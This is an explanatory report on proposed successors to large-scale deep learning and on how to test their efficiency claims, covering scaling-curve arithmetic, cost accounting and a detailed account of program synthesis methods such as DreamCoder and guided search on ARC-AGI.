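# Proposed successors to large-scale deep learning and the evidence for their efficiency claims

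## What would count as a successor to large-scale deep learning

Large-scale deep learning is the method behind the leading AI models of 2026. Developers train a very large neural network by gradient descent on a very large body of text, images and other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Most of the money in AI goes into doing more of this. A minority of researchers, including some founders of the field, expect another method to replace it, and several expect the replacement to need far less data, computation or energy. Their candidates include systems that learn by searching for programs, systems that combine networks with explicit rules, models that predict the world in a compressed form, learning rules and chips modelled on the brain, and evolutionary search without a fixed goal. Judging a candidate requires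 knowing how the present method works and which part of it the candidate would replace.

### How present models work

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The weights store what the network has learned. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion weights.

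Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing, which researchers call the loss. For text, developers cut documents into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. If x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of a document, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

A network that gave the true next token a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 at that position; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. Gradient descent then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

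w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes.

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes these derivatives. Take a chain of only two weights, with input x, middle value h = f(w₁x) and output y = w₂h. The chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂w₂ = L′(y) · h and ∂L/∂w₁ = L′(y) · w₂ · f′(w₁x) · x.

The error term L′(y) appears in both, so the algorithm computes it once at the output and passes it backwards, multiplying in more factors at each layer. A single backward sweep takes about twice as much computation as a forward one and gives the derivative for every weight. Estimating the derivatives by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run for each of a trillion weights.

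The two formulas also show why some researchers dislike backpropagation. The update for w₂ depends on h, so the computer has to keep the forward pass's intermediate values in memory. The update for w₁ depends on w₂, a weight elsewhere in the network, and a synapse in a brain has no evident way to read another synapse. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) lists memory use and biological implausibility as the two standing complaints, and attributes backpropagation's dominance to how efficiently it computes gradients for deep networks.

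Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens. It needs no human labels, because every document already contains its own next token. Further stages follow, which for the fully open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) were midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised finetuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Midtraining is another round of prediction on curated mathematics, science and code, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Midtraining can determine whether the later stages work at all. The guide cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, whose midtraining had lacked material dense in reasoning.

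In the reinforcement learning stage, the network generates several attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and gradient descent makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. The scorer can be a second network trained on human preferences or an ordinary program. For the open model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), software compared mathematical answers with known results and ran code against test cases, rewarding code only when it passed every test. Mellum 2's developers also relied on programmatic checks, because noise from a learned reward model could have dominated the gradient signal (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Backpropagation computes the gradients in this stage too. The developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

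Any successor has to beat a method that is already strong. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that models of 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In October 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics. Patel also cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. AI systems' abilities are uneven and are greatest where a program can check the answer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do a video editor's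 job.

### Why some researchers look further

The sharpest complaint about data comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who founded the company Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton argued that language models gained enormously from absorbing the internet but will run into its limits, because the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger. He dismisses synthetic data, which programs or models generate for training, arguing that any generator is tiny compared with the world it imitates. Javed objects that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are any good.

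The record so far supports this argument only modestly. Patel describes a study, with the Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with network architectures from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Developers have kept finding ways to get more out of human writing, though its supply may be finite.

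Sutton and Javed aim to build a trillion-weight model that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed conceded that this is impossible with current technology, since storing a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the target is plausible if 2,000 watts would be enough today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already need less than 2,000 watts. The target is still an ambition, with no measurements to support it.

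The most widely supported complaint is that models don't learn anything lasting after release. "Their weights never change", Sutton said of released models. If developers simply continue training a model on new material, the new material overwrites the old. This failure, called catastrophic forgetting, was first observed in small networks more than 35 years ago. Companies work around it by mixing old data with new, attaching small trainable add-ons to a frozen model, letting the model look things up in a database, or giving it a longer text to read at once. Patel doubts that notes can replace learning, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* imagines a line of saxophone students, each of whom plays once and leaves written advice for the next. In this example, no amount of advice would let the last student play well on the first attempt. Sutton draws the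 strongest conclusion. As Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarizes it, no amount of scaling will produce learning on the job, and the architecture that does produce it will make present language models obsolete.

Others accept that continual learning is a gap but doubt that closing it requires a new method. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from it. The coding tool Cursor already does a partial version, updating the weights of its autocomplete model from pooled user data. Javed counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because it needs a large batch of data from many users, and an update from one person's stream of experience would still damage what the model knew before.

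The remaining complaint is that language models cope badly with the physical world. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls them "completely helpless" there in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026). Fei-Fei Li, founder of the company World Labs, makes a milder case in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). She argues that language models learn the statistics of text, while a machine that is to act needs the statistics of space and time, such as how objects respond to force. In the Associated Press article *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug is much more complex than predicting the next word because it involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup. Li acknowledges that the alternatives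 have not closed this gap either. Almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in heavily constrained laboratory setups, with few objects and short tasks.

Nearly everyone quoted here has a financial stake. LeCun and Li each raised about $1 billion for companies built on world models, and Li's company, World Labs, announced on its *Research & Insights* page in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD. Amodei's company sells language models. The complaints may still be right, but a defect in the present method is not evidence that a particular rival lacks it or would be cheaper.

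### Four parts that a successor could replace

A successor paradigm is a way of building AI that replaces at least one core part of large-scale deep learning and could overtake it in general ability. There are four core parts:

- The representation is the form in which the system holds what it has learned.
- The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve.
- The learning rule turns experience into changes in the system.
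- The outer search is the process that settles everything else: the architecture, the data and the objective itself. Today that means researchers running experiments, increasingly with AI's help.

| Approach | Representation | Objective | Learning rule | Outer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale deep learning | weights of a large network | predict the next token, then earn reward | gradient descent by backpropagation | experiments judged by fixed measures |
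| Program synthesis | programs in a small language | reproduce the given examples | search over programs | same |
| Neurosymbolic systems | network plus explicit symbols or rules | varies | backpropagation for the network; search or hand-coding for the rules | same |
| JEPA world models | same | predict the representation of missing or future input | same | same |
| Local learning rules | same | often a separate one for each layer | uses only signals available at the connection or layer | same |
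| Spiking networks | network whose units send brief pulses | same | backpropagation with a substitute derivative, or a local rule | same |
| Open-ended evolution | varies | no single fixed goal | variation and selection, sometimes with gradient descent inside | keeps producing new problems and designs |

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different definition, in which a new era begins when any one of four events occurs: general intelligence at human level, a learning paradigm that replaces backpropagation, AI that improves itself, or ecosystems of AI systems that evolve without human direction. All but the second are outcomes that the present method might reach by growing. This report defines a successor by its parts because judging efficiency requires separating a change of method from a good result.

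The condition that a successor "could overtake" the present method is harder to apply. Javed argues that the field is in a local minimum, so results on a new path will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and that large companies with products to sell cannot accept that temporary decline. This is plausible, but the same argument could excuse any failure. A low score today therefore doesn't rule a candidate out, but its advocates should provide some evidence that its gap with the present method narrows as the system grows.

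### Hard cases

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a compressed description of missing or future input instead of the raw pixels or words. Developers still train it by backpropagation, and its knowledge is still stored in network weights. It qualifies as a candidate only because of its new objective, which limits the savings its advocates can claim. The objective may reduce how much the network has to learn, but it doesn't reduce the computation in each backward pass. Many other products sold as world models do not qualify. For example, a video generator that learns to produce realistic frames by gradient descent applies the existing method to different data.

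A language model that writes and runs programs is partly a program synthesiser. It proposes code, executes it and keeps what passes the tests, and models such as Apertus 1.5 also do this during training. But the knowledge that makes the proposals good came from next-token prediction and is stored in the weights, so program search adds to large-scale deep learning here without replacing any core part of it.

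Faster attention is easier to classify. Attention is the operation by which a network weighs the earlier tokens of a text against one another, and in its standard form the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a compressed, sparse version, along with Muon, a different procedure for turning gradients into weight changes. Both fit within ordinary pretraining and post-training, and Muon still needs the gradients that backpropagation supplies. They are improvements within the paradigm, however much computation they save. State-space models such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length, also belong to the paradigm, although *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* counts them among the candidates for a new era.

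Spiking networks can be trained with backpropagation, as conventional deep networks are. A spiking neuron either emits a pulse or doesn't, so the derivative of its output is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation has no useful gradient to pass back. Researchers therefore replace the derivative with a smooth approximation called a surrogate gradient. The strongest directly trained example in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) is QKFormer, a network with 65 million weights trained with backpropagation. It classified 85.65% of images correctly on ImageNet-1k, a standard test with a thousand categories, which is comparable to conventional networks of modest size.

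Sutton's proposal is a borderline case because it changes the learning rule without discarding it. Sutton describes continual backprop as exactly like backpropagation except that it keeps adding new units with random weights, which gradient descent then tests. Sutton would also learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. Javed thinks a developer would have to train a new model from scratch to use this method, but that model could still be a large network that learns from text.

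AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, which raises the question of whether automating the outer search would count as a successor. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects this automation to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". That is right for now under the definition by parts, because the experimenter changes but the goal is still to improve fixed measures such as the loss on unseen text. AI systems could discover a successor, but it would count as one because of the part it replaced.

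### Replacement, component or tool

The hard cases suggest that a good idea from outside the present method may end up being used in one of three ways. It may replace part of the method, so that developers build leading systems without that part. It may become a component of the method, as code execution has become a component of reinforcement learning. Or it may become a tool that a finished model calls, like a database or a program interpreter, without changing how developers train the model.

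An efficiency figure means something different in each case. If a component makes a fraction f of the total cost k times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If a component accounts for half of a system's cost, making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half. Developers of large models also benefit from that saving, so the rival that invented the component gets no closer to overtaking them. The cost of using a tool should include the cost of the model that decides when to call it and what input to give it. Only a replacement could make the whole system a thousand times cheaper, and only if what it replaces accounts for nearly all of the cost.

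## What an efficiency claim measures

One method can be more efficient than another in at least five ways: it can need fewer examples, less computation in training, less money per answer, less energy, or fewer parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Researchers often report one of these quantities and assume the others change with it. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of network and found that their ranking by number of parameters could reverse when they were ranked by number of operations or by speed.

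### Five kinds of efficiency

A developer can train on fewer examples by using more computation on each. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. They went over the text 8 to 16 times, used networks up to 140 times larger than is usual for so little text, penalised large weights 30 times more strongly than usual to prevent memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. By their estimate, an ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result this approach can reach. Training one network of 300 million weights for 16 passes takes about 480 times as much computation as the usual run on the same text, a single pass with 10 million weights. Each additional network requires that much computation again in training, and also adds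 to the computation needed for every answer. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation per answer by training a single network to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the benefit.

Researchers usually count training computation in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A system can use less computation in training but more for each answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a language model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem and a second network picked the most promising one. The pair beat a model with 175 billion weights that had taken 26 times as much computation to train, but each answer took 200 times as much computation as a single attempt by the small model.

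Developers of commercial models usually make the opposite trade, deliberately using extra computation in training so that answering users takes less. For any training budget, the compute-optimal mix of network size and amount of text is the one that gives the lowest loss. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the best choice shifts towards smaller networks and more text once the computation used to answer users is also counted. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text.

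Energy use depends on the machine as well as the method. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that operation counts miss memory access, communication between chips and how fully a program uses the hardware. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and energy by arranging the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory, without changing the number of operations. Fewer operations also may not save energy. Setting most of a network's weights to zero greatly reduces the theoretical operations, but Dehghani and colleagues report that current chips can't process the scattered weights that remain as efficiently as full blocks of numbers. If a sparse network needs a tenth of the operations and the chip performs them at a twentieth of the usual rate while drawing the same power, the network uses twice as much energy.

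The number of parameters is the easiest quantity to report and probably the least informative. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes. The medium-sized Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, had 127 million parameters, against 223 million for a standard Transformer, the attention-based network behind present language models. But the Universal Transformer needed 78% more operations for each pass than the standard one and scored lower on all three sets of language tests. The Switch Transformer, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, had nine times as many parameters as the standard Transformer but needed only 11% more operations and scored slightly higher.

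### The compute-equivalent gain

A five-point improvement on one test may be worth more than a five-point improvement on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert improvements into training computation. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the old method's training computation would have to grow to match the new method's performance. The calculation has four steps:

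1. Train a model with the old method on a budget C, using the compute-optimal mix, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method on the same budget C and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the budget C′ at which the old method would also reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the old method would need five times the computation. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third step, because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and could often give only a lower bound.

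A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the test used to measure it, and the ratio becomes enormous where extra training barely helps the old method. Google researchers fine-tuned a language model on carefully cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated from a fitted line that this improved results on MATH, a set of competition problems, as much as a 1,700-fold increase in training computation would, or a 1.2 million-fold increase when the model also took a majority vote among many solutions. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, the same fine-tuning was equivalent to a 5-fold increase.

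Multiplying separate gains overstates the total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main improvements to language models since the Transformer's predecessors. The individual gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold one. A similar shortfall is likely when advocates multiply savings from the algorithm, the data and the chip, unless someone has measured the combination.

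### How the gain changes with scale

A single number describes the gain only if the gain is the same at every budget. Often it isn't. The loss of a language model can't fall to zero, because text is never fully predictable. Subtracting the unavoidable part leaves the reducible error R, which in many experiments falls with training computation C along a simple curve:

R = a · C^(−α).

The constant a sets the starting level of the error, and the scaling exponent α determines how fast the error falls as computation increases. Halving the error takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much computation when α = 0.05, and about a thousand times as much when α = 0.10.

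Suppose the incumbent method has α = 0.05 and a challenger has α = 0.04. At 10^16 operations the challenger reaches the error that the incumbent reaches at 10^18, a hundredfold gain. Writing b for the challenger's constant, the two errors are equal when

a · (10^18)^(−0.05) = b · (10^16)^(−0.04), so b/a = 10^(−0.26).

The curves cross at C = 10^26, where C^0.01 = 10^0.26. There the gain has shrunk to 1, and beyond it the challenger is the worse method. The largest training runs are already about this size, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026).

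If a challenger with α = 0.10 only ties with the incumbent at 10^18 operations, it needs 10^22 operations to match what the incumbent achieves with 10^26, a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency.

| Incumbent's budget | Challenger with α = 0.04 needs | Gain | Challenger with α = 0.10 needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^11 | 1,000 | 10^16 | 0.01 |
| 10^18 | 10^16 | 100 | 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 | 10^20 | 100 |
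| 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 | 10^22 | 10,000 |

If β is the challenger's exponent, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the incumbent's budget. This gain grows with C when β is larger than α and shrinks when β is smaller. An experiment at the top of the table would favour the wrong challenger by a factor of 100,000.

"The gain at 10^26" is ambiguous even when both curves are known exactly, because 10^26 could be either method's budget. In the table, it is the incumbent's budget, and the gain depends on how little compute the challenger needs to match the incumbent's error. In the four-step procedure, it is the challenger's budget, and the gain depends on how much compute the incumbent would need to match the challenger's error. For a challenger with α = 0.10, the gain is 10,000 by the first definition and 100 million by the second, because the incumbent would need a budget of 10^34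 to reach the same error. Davidson and colleagues note that the two definitions agree only when the gain doesn't vary with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues measured a real pair of curves, one for a modern Transformer and one for an LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer at a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much at 2.5. They then extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and added the other improvements they had studied, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold.

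The extrapolation deserves much less trust than the measurement, which used networks with at most 29 million weights. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to the measured error at 10^16 operations, gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* described an earlier version of this extrapolation, which spanned five orders of magnitude, as heroic.

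There is also evidence against large changes in the exponent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to historical results and found that changes in the exponent contributed negligibly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because budgets grew steadily over the same years, so a steeper curve would produce much the same record as a stream of new improvements. A controlled comparison separates the two better than historical data does.

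In practice, many challengers have resembled the one with α = 0.04. Tay and colleagues found that several architectures matched or beat the standard Transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. When they moved from medium to large networks, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) improved by 8.4% for the standard Transformer but by only 2.7% for the Performer, a design with cheaper attention. Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject a method that would do better at scale. A researcher who tried the α = 0.10 challenger at 10^16 operations would find that it needed a hundred times as much computation as the incumbent, and might well abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may be hard to recognise without large experiments, which gives some support to Javed's argument that a new approach may look worse at first.

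### Costs that headline ratios leave out

The definition counts only training computation, so it leaves out anything a system receives from elsewhere. The oldest example is knowledge that people build in. A program synthesiser may find a rule from three examples because its designers chose a small language in which the right rule is short. Computation is a poor measure of the work people contribute. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues review, people marked 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong. Training on these labels used about 0.001% as much computation as pretraining and produced an eightfold gain. At five seconds a label, the marking took more than a thousand hours.

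A larger omission is the computation used to train pretrained parts. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a compressed version of the early language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training computation. But DistilBERT learned by imitating BERT, so the first copy took 103% once BERT's own training is counted. The total per student falls if the same teacher trains many students. Orca, a 13-billion-weight model, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and roughly matched ChatGPT with about a tenth of the training computation. Davidson and colleagues point out that this technique can't improve the largest models, because it requires a better model as the teacher. SpikingBrain, a brain-inspired language model, likewise starts from a conventional model's pretrained weights. Inherited training can reduce the computation needed to build a new system, but it doesn't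 show that the new method could have produced the inherited ability.

Some systems have been trained for what the test measures. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, showed a gain of more than 3,900 when human judges rated how well it followed instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. The training directly optimised the judges' preference, so the figure is real but is weak evidence about efficiency in general.

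Comparing a specialized model with a general baseline creates a related problem. Minerva, the model trained on cleaned scientific text, outperformed PaLM on two sets of hard mathematical problems with 8 billion weights against PaLM's 540 billion. That is a gain of more than 67 times in model size, but PaLM's training also gave it abilities that the comparison doesn't measure. A fairer baseline would be a conventional model of similar size with the same specialist training. Here, that baseline would be Minerva itself, since it is a conventional network that began as a pretrained PaLM.

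The compute used in discarded searches is harder to measure because papers seldom list them. Gundlach and colleagues do report that, for each architecture and size, they tried eight step sizes, using 5% of a compute-optimal run for each, so tuning took another 40% of the compute of such a run. They tuned both architectures the same way, which keeps the comparison fair. A developer who evolves thousands of designs and reports only the compute used to train the best one has left out nearly all of the compute used.

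### Cost per task

All these costs can go into one sum. If F is everything a developer pays once, N the number of tasks the system will perform and v the cost of each answer, then

cost per task = F/N + v.

The word-problem experiment shows how much N matters. Running a network takes about 2 operations per weight per token, and training it takes about 6, including the backward sweep. Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens, and a solution was about 200 tokens long. For the model with 175 billion weights, F is therefore 3.15 × 10^23 operations and v is 70 trillion. For the small model, F is 26 times smaller, but v is about 540 trillion because each problem takes 100 attempts and a checker.

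| Number of answers | Small model with checker | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12,700 trillion operations per answer | 315,000 trillion |
| 650 million | 560 trillion | 560 trillion |
| 10 billion | 540 trillion | 100 trillion |

For a research project the small system is about 25 times cheaper. For a popular product it is more than five times dearer.

The formula also shows how specialisation can raise the cost per task. A general model spreads its F over all its uses. A rival that needs new rules or a new training run for each kind of problem incurs F again each time and has a smaller N to spread it over. Comparisons of published costs per task, including those for the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore depend on whether the costs include F or only v.

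### Equal performance and a current baseline

A method that is almost as good as the incumbent with half the computation may be no improvement. With α = 0.05, an incumbent that accepts a 5% higher reducible error can cut its training computation by a factor of 2.65. Dehghani and colleagues reject such claims because the incumbent may never have been tuned for efficiency and might win if it were. They cite an image classifier that improved faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but reached a lower final accuracy.

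Claims of equal performance need a margin fixed before the experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting this margin at the largest difference that would still count as "the same", then checking that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is not enough, since a small experiment will often miss a real difference.

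A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look faster when it isn't. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-examined ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard procedure for turning gradients into weight changes. The alternatives' inventors had claimed that they made training 1.4 to 2 times faster. The paper found that correcting one setting, the step size, in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times faster for networks of 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times faster for networks of 1.2 billion.

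An old baseline inflates a ratio far more. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a developer can now match it for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively divides this 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. The whole fall occurred within large-scale deep learning, so the developers of a proposed successor could claim a 600-fold advantage over the original GPT-2 without improving on current practice.

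### A checklist for efficiency claims

The following sections put five questions to each candidate:

- Same task: did both systems take the same test under the same rules, with comparable preparation for it?
- Same performance: did the challenger reach the incumbent's level, within a margin set beforehand?
- Full cost: does the figure include human-built knowledge, pretrained parts, tailored training and discarded searches, and over how many tasks does it spread them?
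- Several scales: did anyone measure the gap at three or more sizes, and did it widen or narrow as the systems grew?
- Current baseline: was the opponent a recent, well-tuned system, and as specialised as the challenger?

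## Program synthesis: learning by searching for programs

A program synthesiser stores what it learns as a program and finds that program by search. A pure synthesiser has no weights to adjust and no gradient to follow, so it would replace the representation, the objective and the learning rule of large-scale deep learning. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys mixed forms, in which programs may call neural components and gradients help with the search. All these methods are attractive because they can sometimes learn a rule from two or three examples, but the obstacle is the number of programs to search through.

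### Why a few examples can be enough

A synthesiser receives input-output pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), produced by an unknown rule. It searches for a program p with p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair. The aim is for p to be right on new inputs too. Suppose the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 15. A program that adds 1 to each number, drops every result of 3 or less and sums the rest fits this example. So do two simpler programs, "sum the list and add 1" and "triple the largest number". A second example, in which [2, 2, 7] gives 8, rules out both simpler programs, which would give 12 and 21.

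Countless other programs still fit, including one that just stores the two answers. Synthesisers often choose among them by description length:

score(p) = L(p) + Σ E(yᵢ, p(xᵢ)).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to write the program down, and E is the number of bits needed to correct its output. The best program has the lowest total. In a language with 100 primitives (basic operations), naming one step takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, so a five-step program takes about 33. If the examples contain three output grids of 10 by 10 cells in ten colours, storing the grids cell by cell takes about 1,000 bits. Correcting one wrong cell takes about 10 bits, to specify the cell and its correct colour. A sixth step is therefore worth adding if it repairs even one cell.

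Short programs can generalise because there are so few of them. The language above has 10^10 five-step programs, while there are 10^300 ways to colour the three grids, so a program unrelated to the rule would almost never reproduce all three by luck. But this argument doesn't exclude programs that are similar to the rule but wrong. If red is the most common colour in every example, "recolour the red cells" and "recolour the cells of the most common colour" fit equally well, and the shorter one may be wrong.

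How short a program is also depends on the language it is written in. "Rotate the largest object" is a single step if somebody has already written primitives for objects and rotation, and a long routine otherwise. Much of the ability to learn from three examples therefore comes from the domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose primitives people choose for one kind of problem.

### The cost of search

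Each additional step multiplies the number of candidates by the number of primitives. A neural network can greatly reduce this number by using the examples to propose a few likely primitives for each step, but if it leaves out the right one, the search misses the solution.

| Search | Options kept per step | Chance of keeping the right one | Five steps: candidates | Solutions retained | Ten steps: candidates | Solutions retained |
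|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 100 | 100% | 10^10 | 100% | 10^20 | 100% |
| Narrow guide | 5 | 90% | 3,125 | 59% | 9.8 million | 35% |
| Wide guide | 20 | 99% | 3.2 million | 95% | 10^13 | 90% |

The narrow guide makes the five-step search 3.2 million times smaller but misses 41% of the solutions. The number of candidates still grows fivefold with each added step.

A more careful search gives unlikely programs less time instead of discarding them. Suppose each program p gets a share of the running time equal to its probability q(p) under the guide. A correct program that runs for time t(p) then finishes after a total of about t(p)/q(p), a result that goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a five-step program, q is 10^−10 without a guide and 1/32 with a guide that gives the right primitive a probability of one half at every step. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*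 (2025) extends Levin's guarantees to searches in which a language model supplies the probabilities.

Program synthesis should therefore do much worse when rules are longer, and it does. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the hidden rule. Puzzles in the second version usually combine two or more rules. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that program synthesis scored only a third to a half as high on the second version as on the first. Neural systems' scores fell by about as much, however, so the computation that search requires can't be the whole explanation.

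### From enumeration to a growing library

The simplest synthesiser enumerates programs in order of length. It runs every one-step program on the example inputs, keeps one program for each distinct set of results, extends those by one step, and repeats until a program produces all the example outputs. This works well when the language is small and the rules are short. Sumit Gulwani's 2011 method for editing text in spreadsheets is a classic example of search in a hand-made language, and a hand-coded brute-force search won the first ARC-AGI contest in 2020 by solving about 20% of the hidden tasks.

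DeepCoder, a 2017 system for list-processing problems, added a neural network to guide the search. DeepCoder generated programs, ran them to produce examples, and trained the network to predict from the examples which primitives a program contained. The search then tried the predicted primitives first. Such training data takes almost no effort to produce, because a computer can write and run as many random programs as needed.

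A program search can be much faster than brute force and still solve few puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2026) describes a guided search in a purpose-built language of objects and transformations. The search was 235 times as fast as brute force, but it solved 13.5% of the training puzzles and only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. The drop suggests that the language suited the training puzzles better than the evaluation puzzles, and that mismatch may be a larger problem than search speed.

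*DreamCoder* (2020) was the most influential attempt to have the system improve its own language. It repeats three phases:

1. While awake, it searches for programs that solve the current tasks, with a neural network as guide.
2. In the first sleep phase, it looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions and adds them to the language as new primitives.
3. In the second sleep phase, it samples "fantasy" programs from the enlarged language, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network to predict the program from the task.

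Larger building blocks make solutions shorter. If ten new routines join 100 primitives and reduce a five-step solution to three steps, an unguided search has 1.3 million candidates to try, down from 10 billion. Useless routines enlarge the search, since they add options at every step. Doubling the number of building blocks from 100 to 200 without shortening any solution would make a five-step search 32 times larger.

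The developers applied DreamCoder to eight domains. On text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved about 4% within a ten-minute limit before learning and about 80% afterwards. This is strong evidence that a learned library and a trained guide can make search practical. But people still chose the starting primitives and practice tasks for each domain, and every success involved short programs on clean symbolic data.

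### Gradient search in a learned language

Gradients can guide a search over neural network weights because a small change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly. Programs are hard to search this way because changing one instruction can change the output completely, and no instruction lies halfway between "sort" and "reverse". *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by training a network to invent a language in which such halfway points exist.

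Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter, has two networks. The first reads the examples and writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which have no fixed meaning when training begins. The second executes the tokens one at a time, and each token changes an intermediate result. In training, the system infers a program from all but one of a task's examples, then predicts the output of the one left out. A penalty on using many different tokens encourages it to reuse a few.

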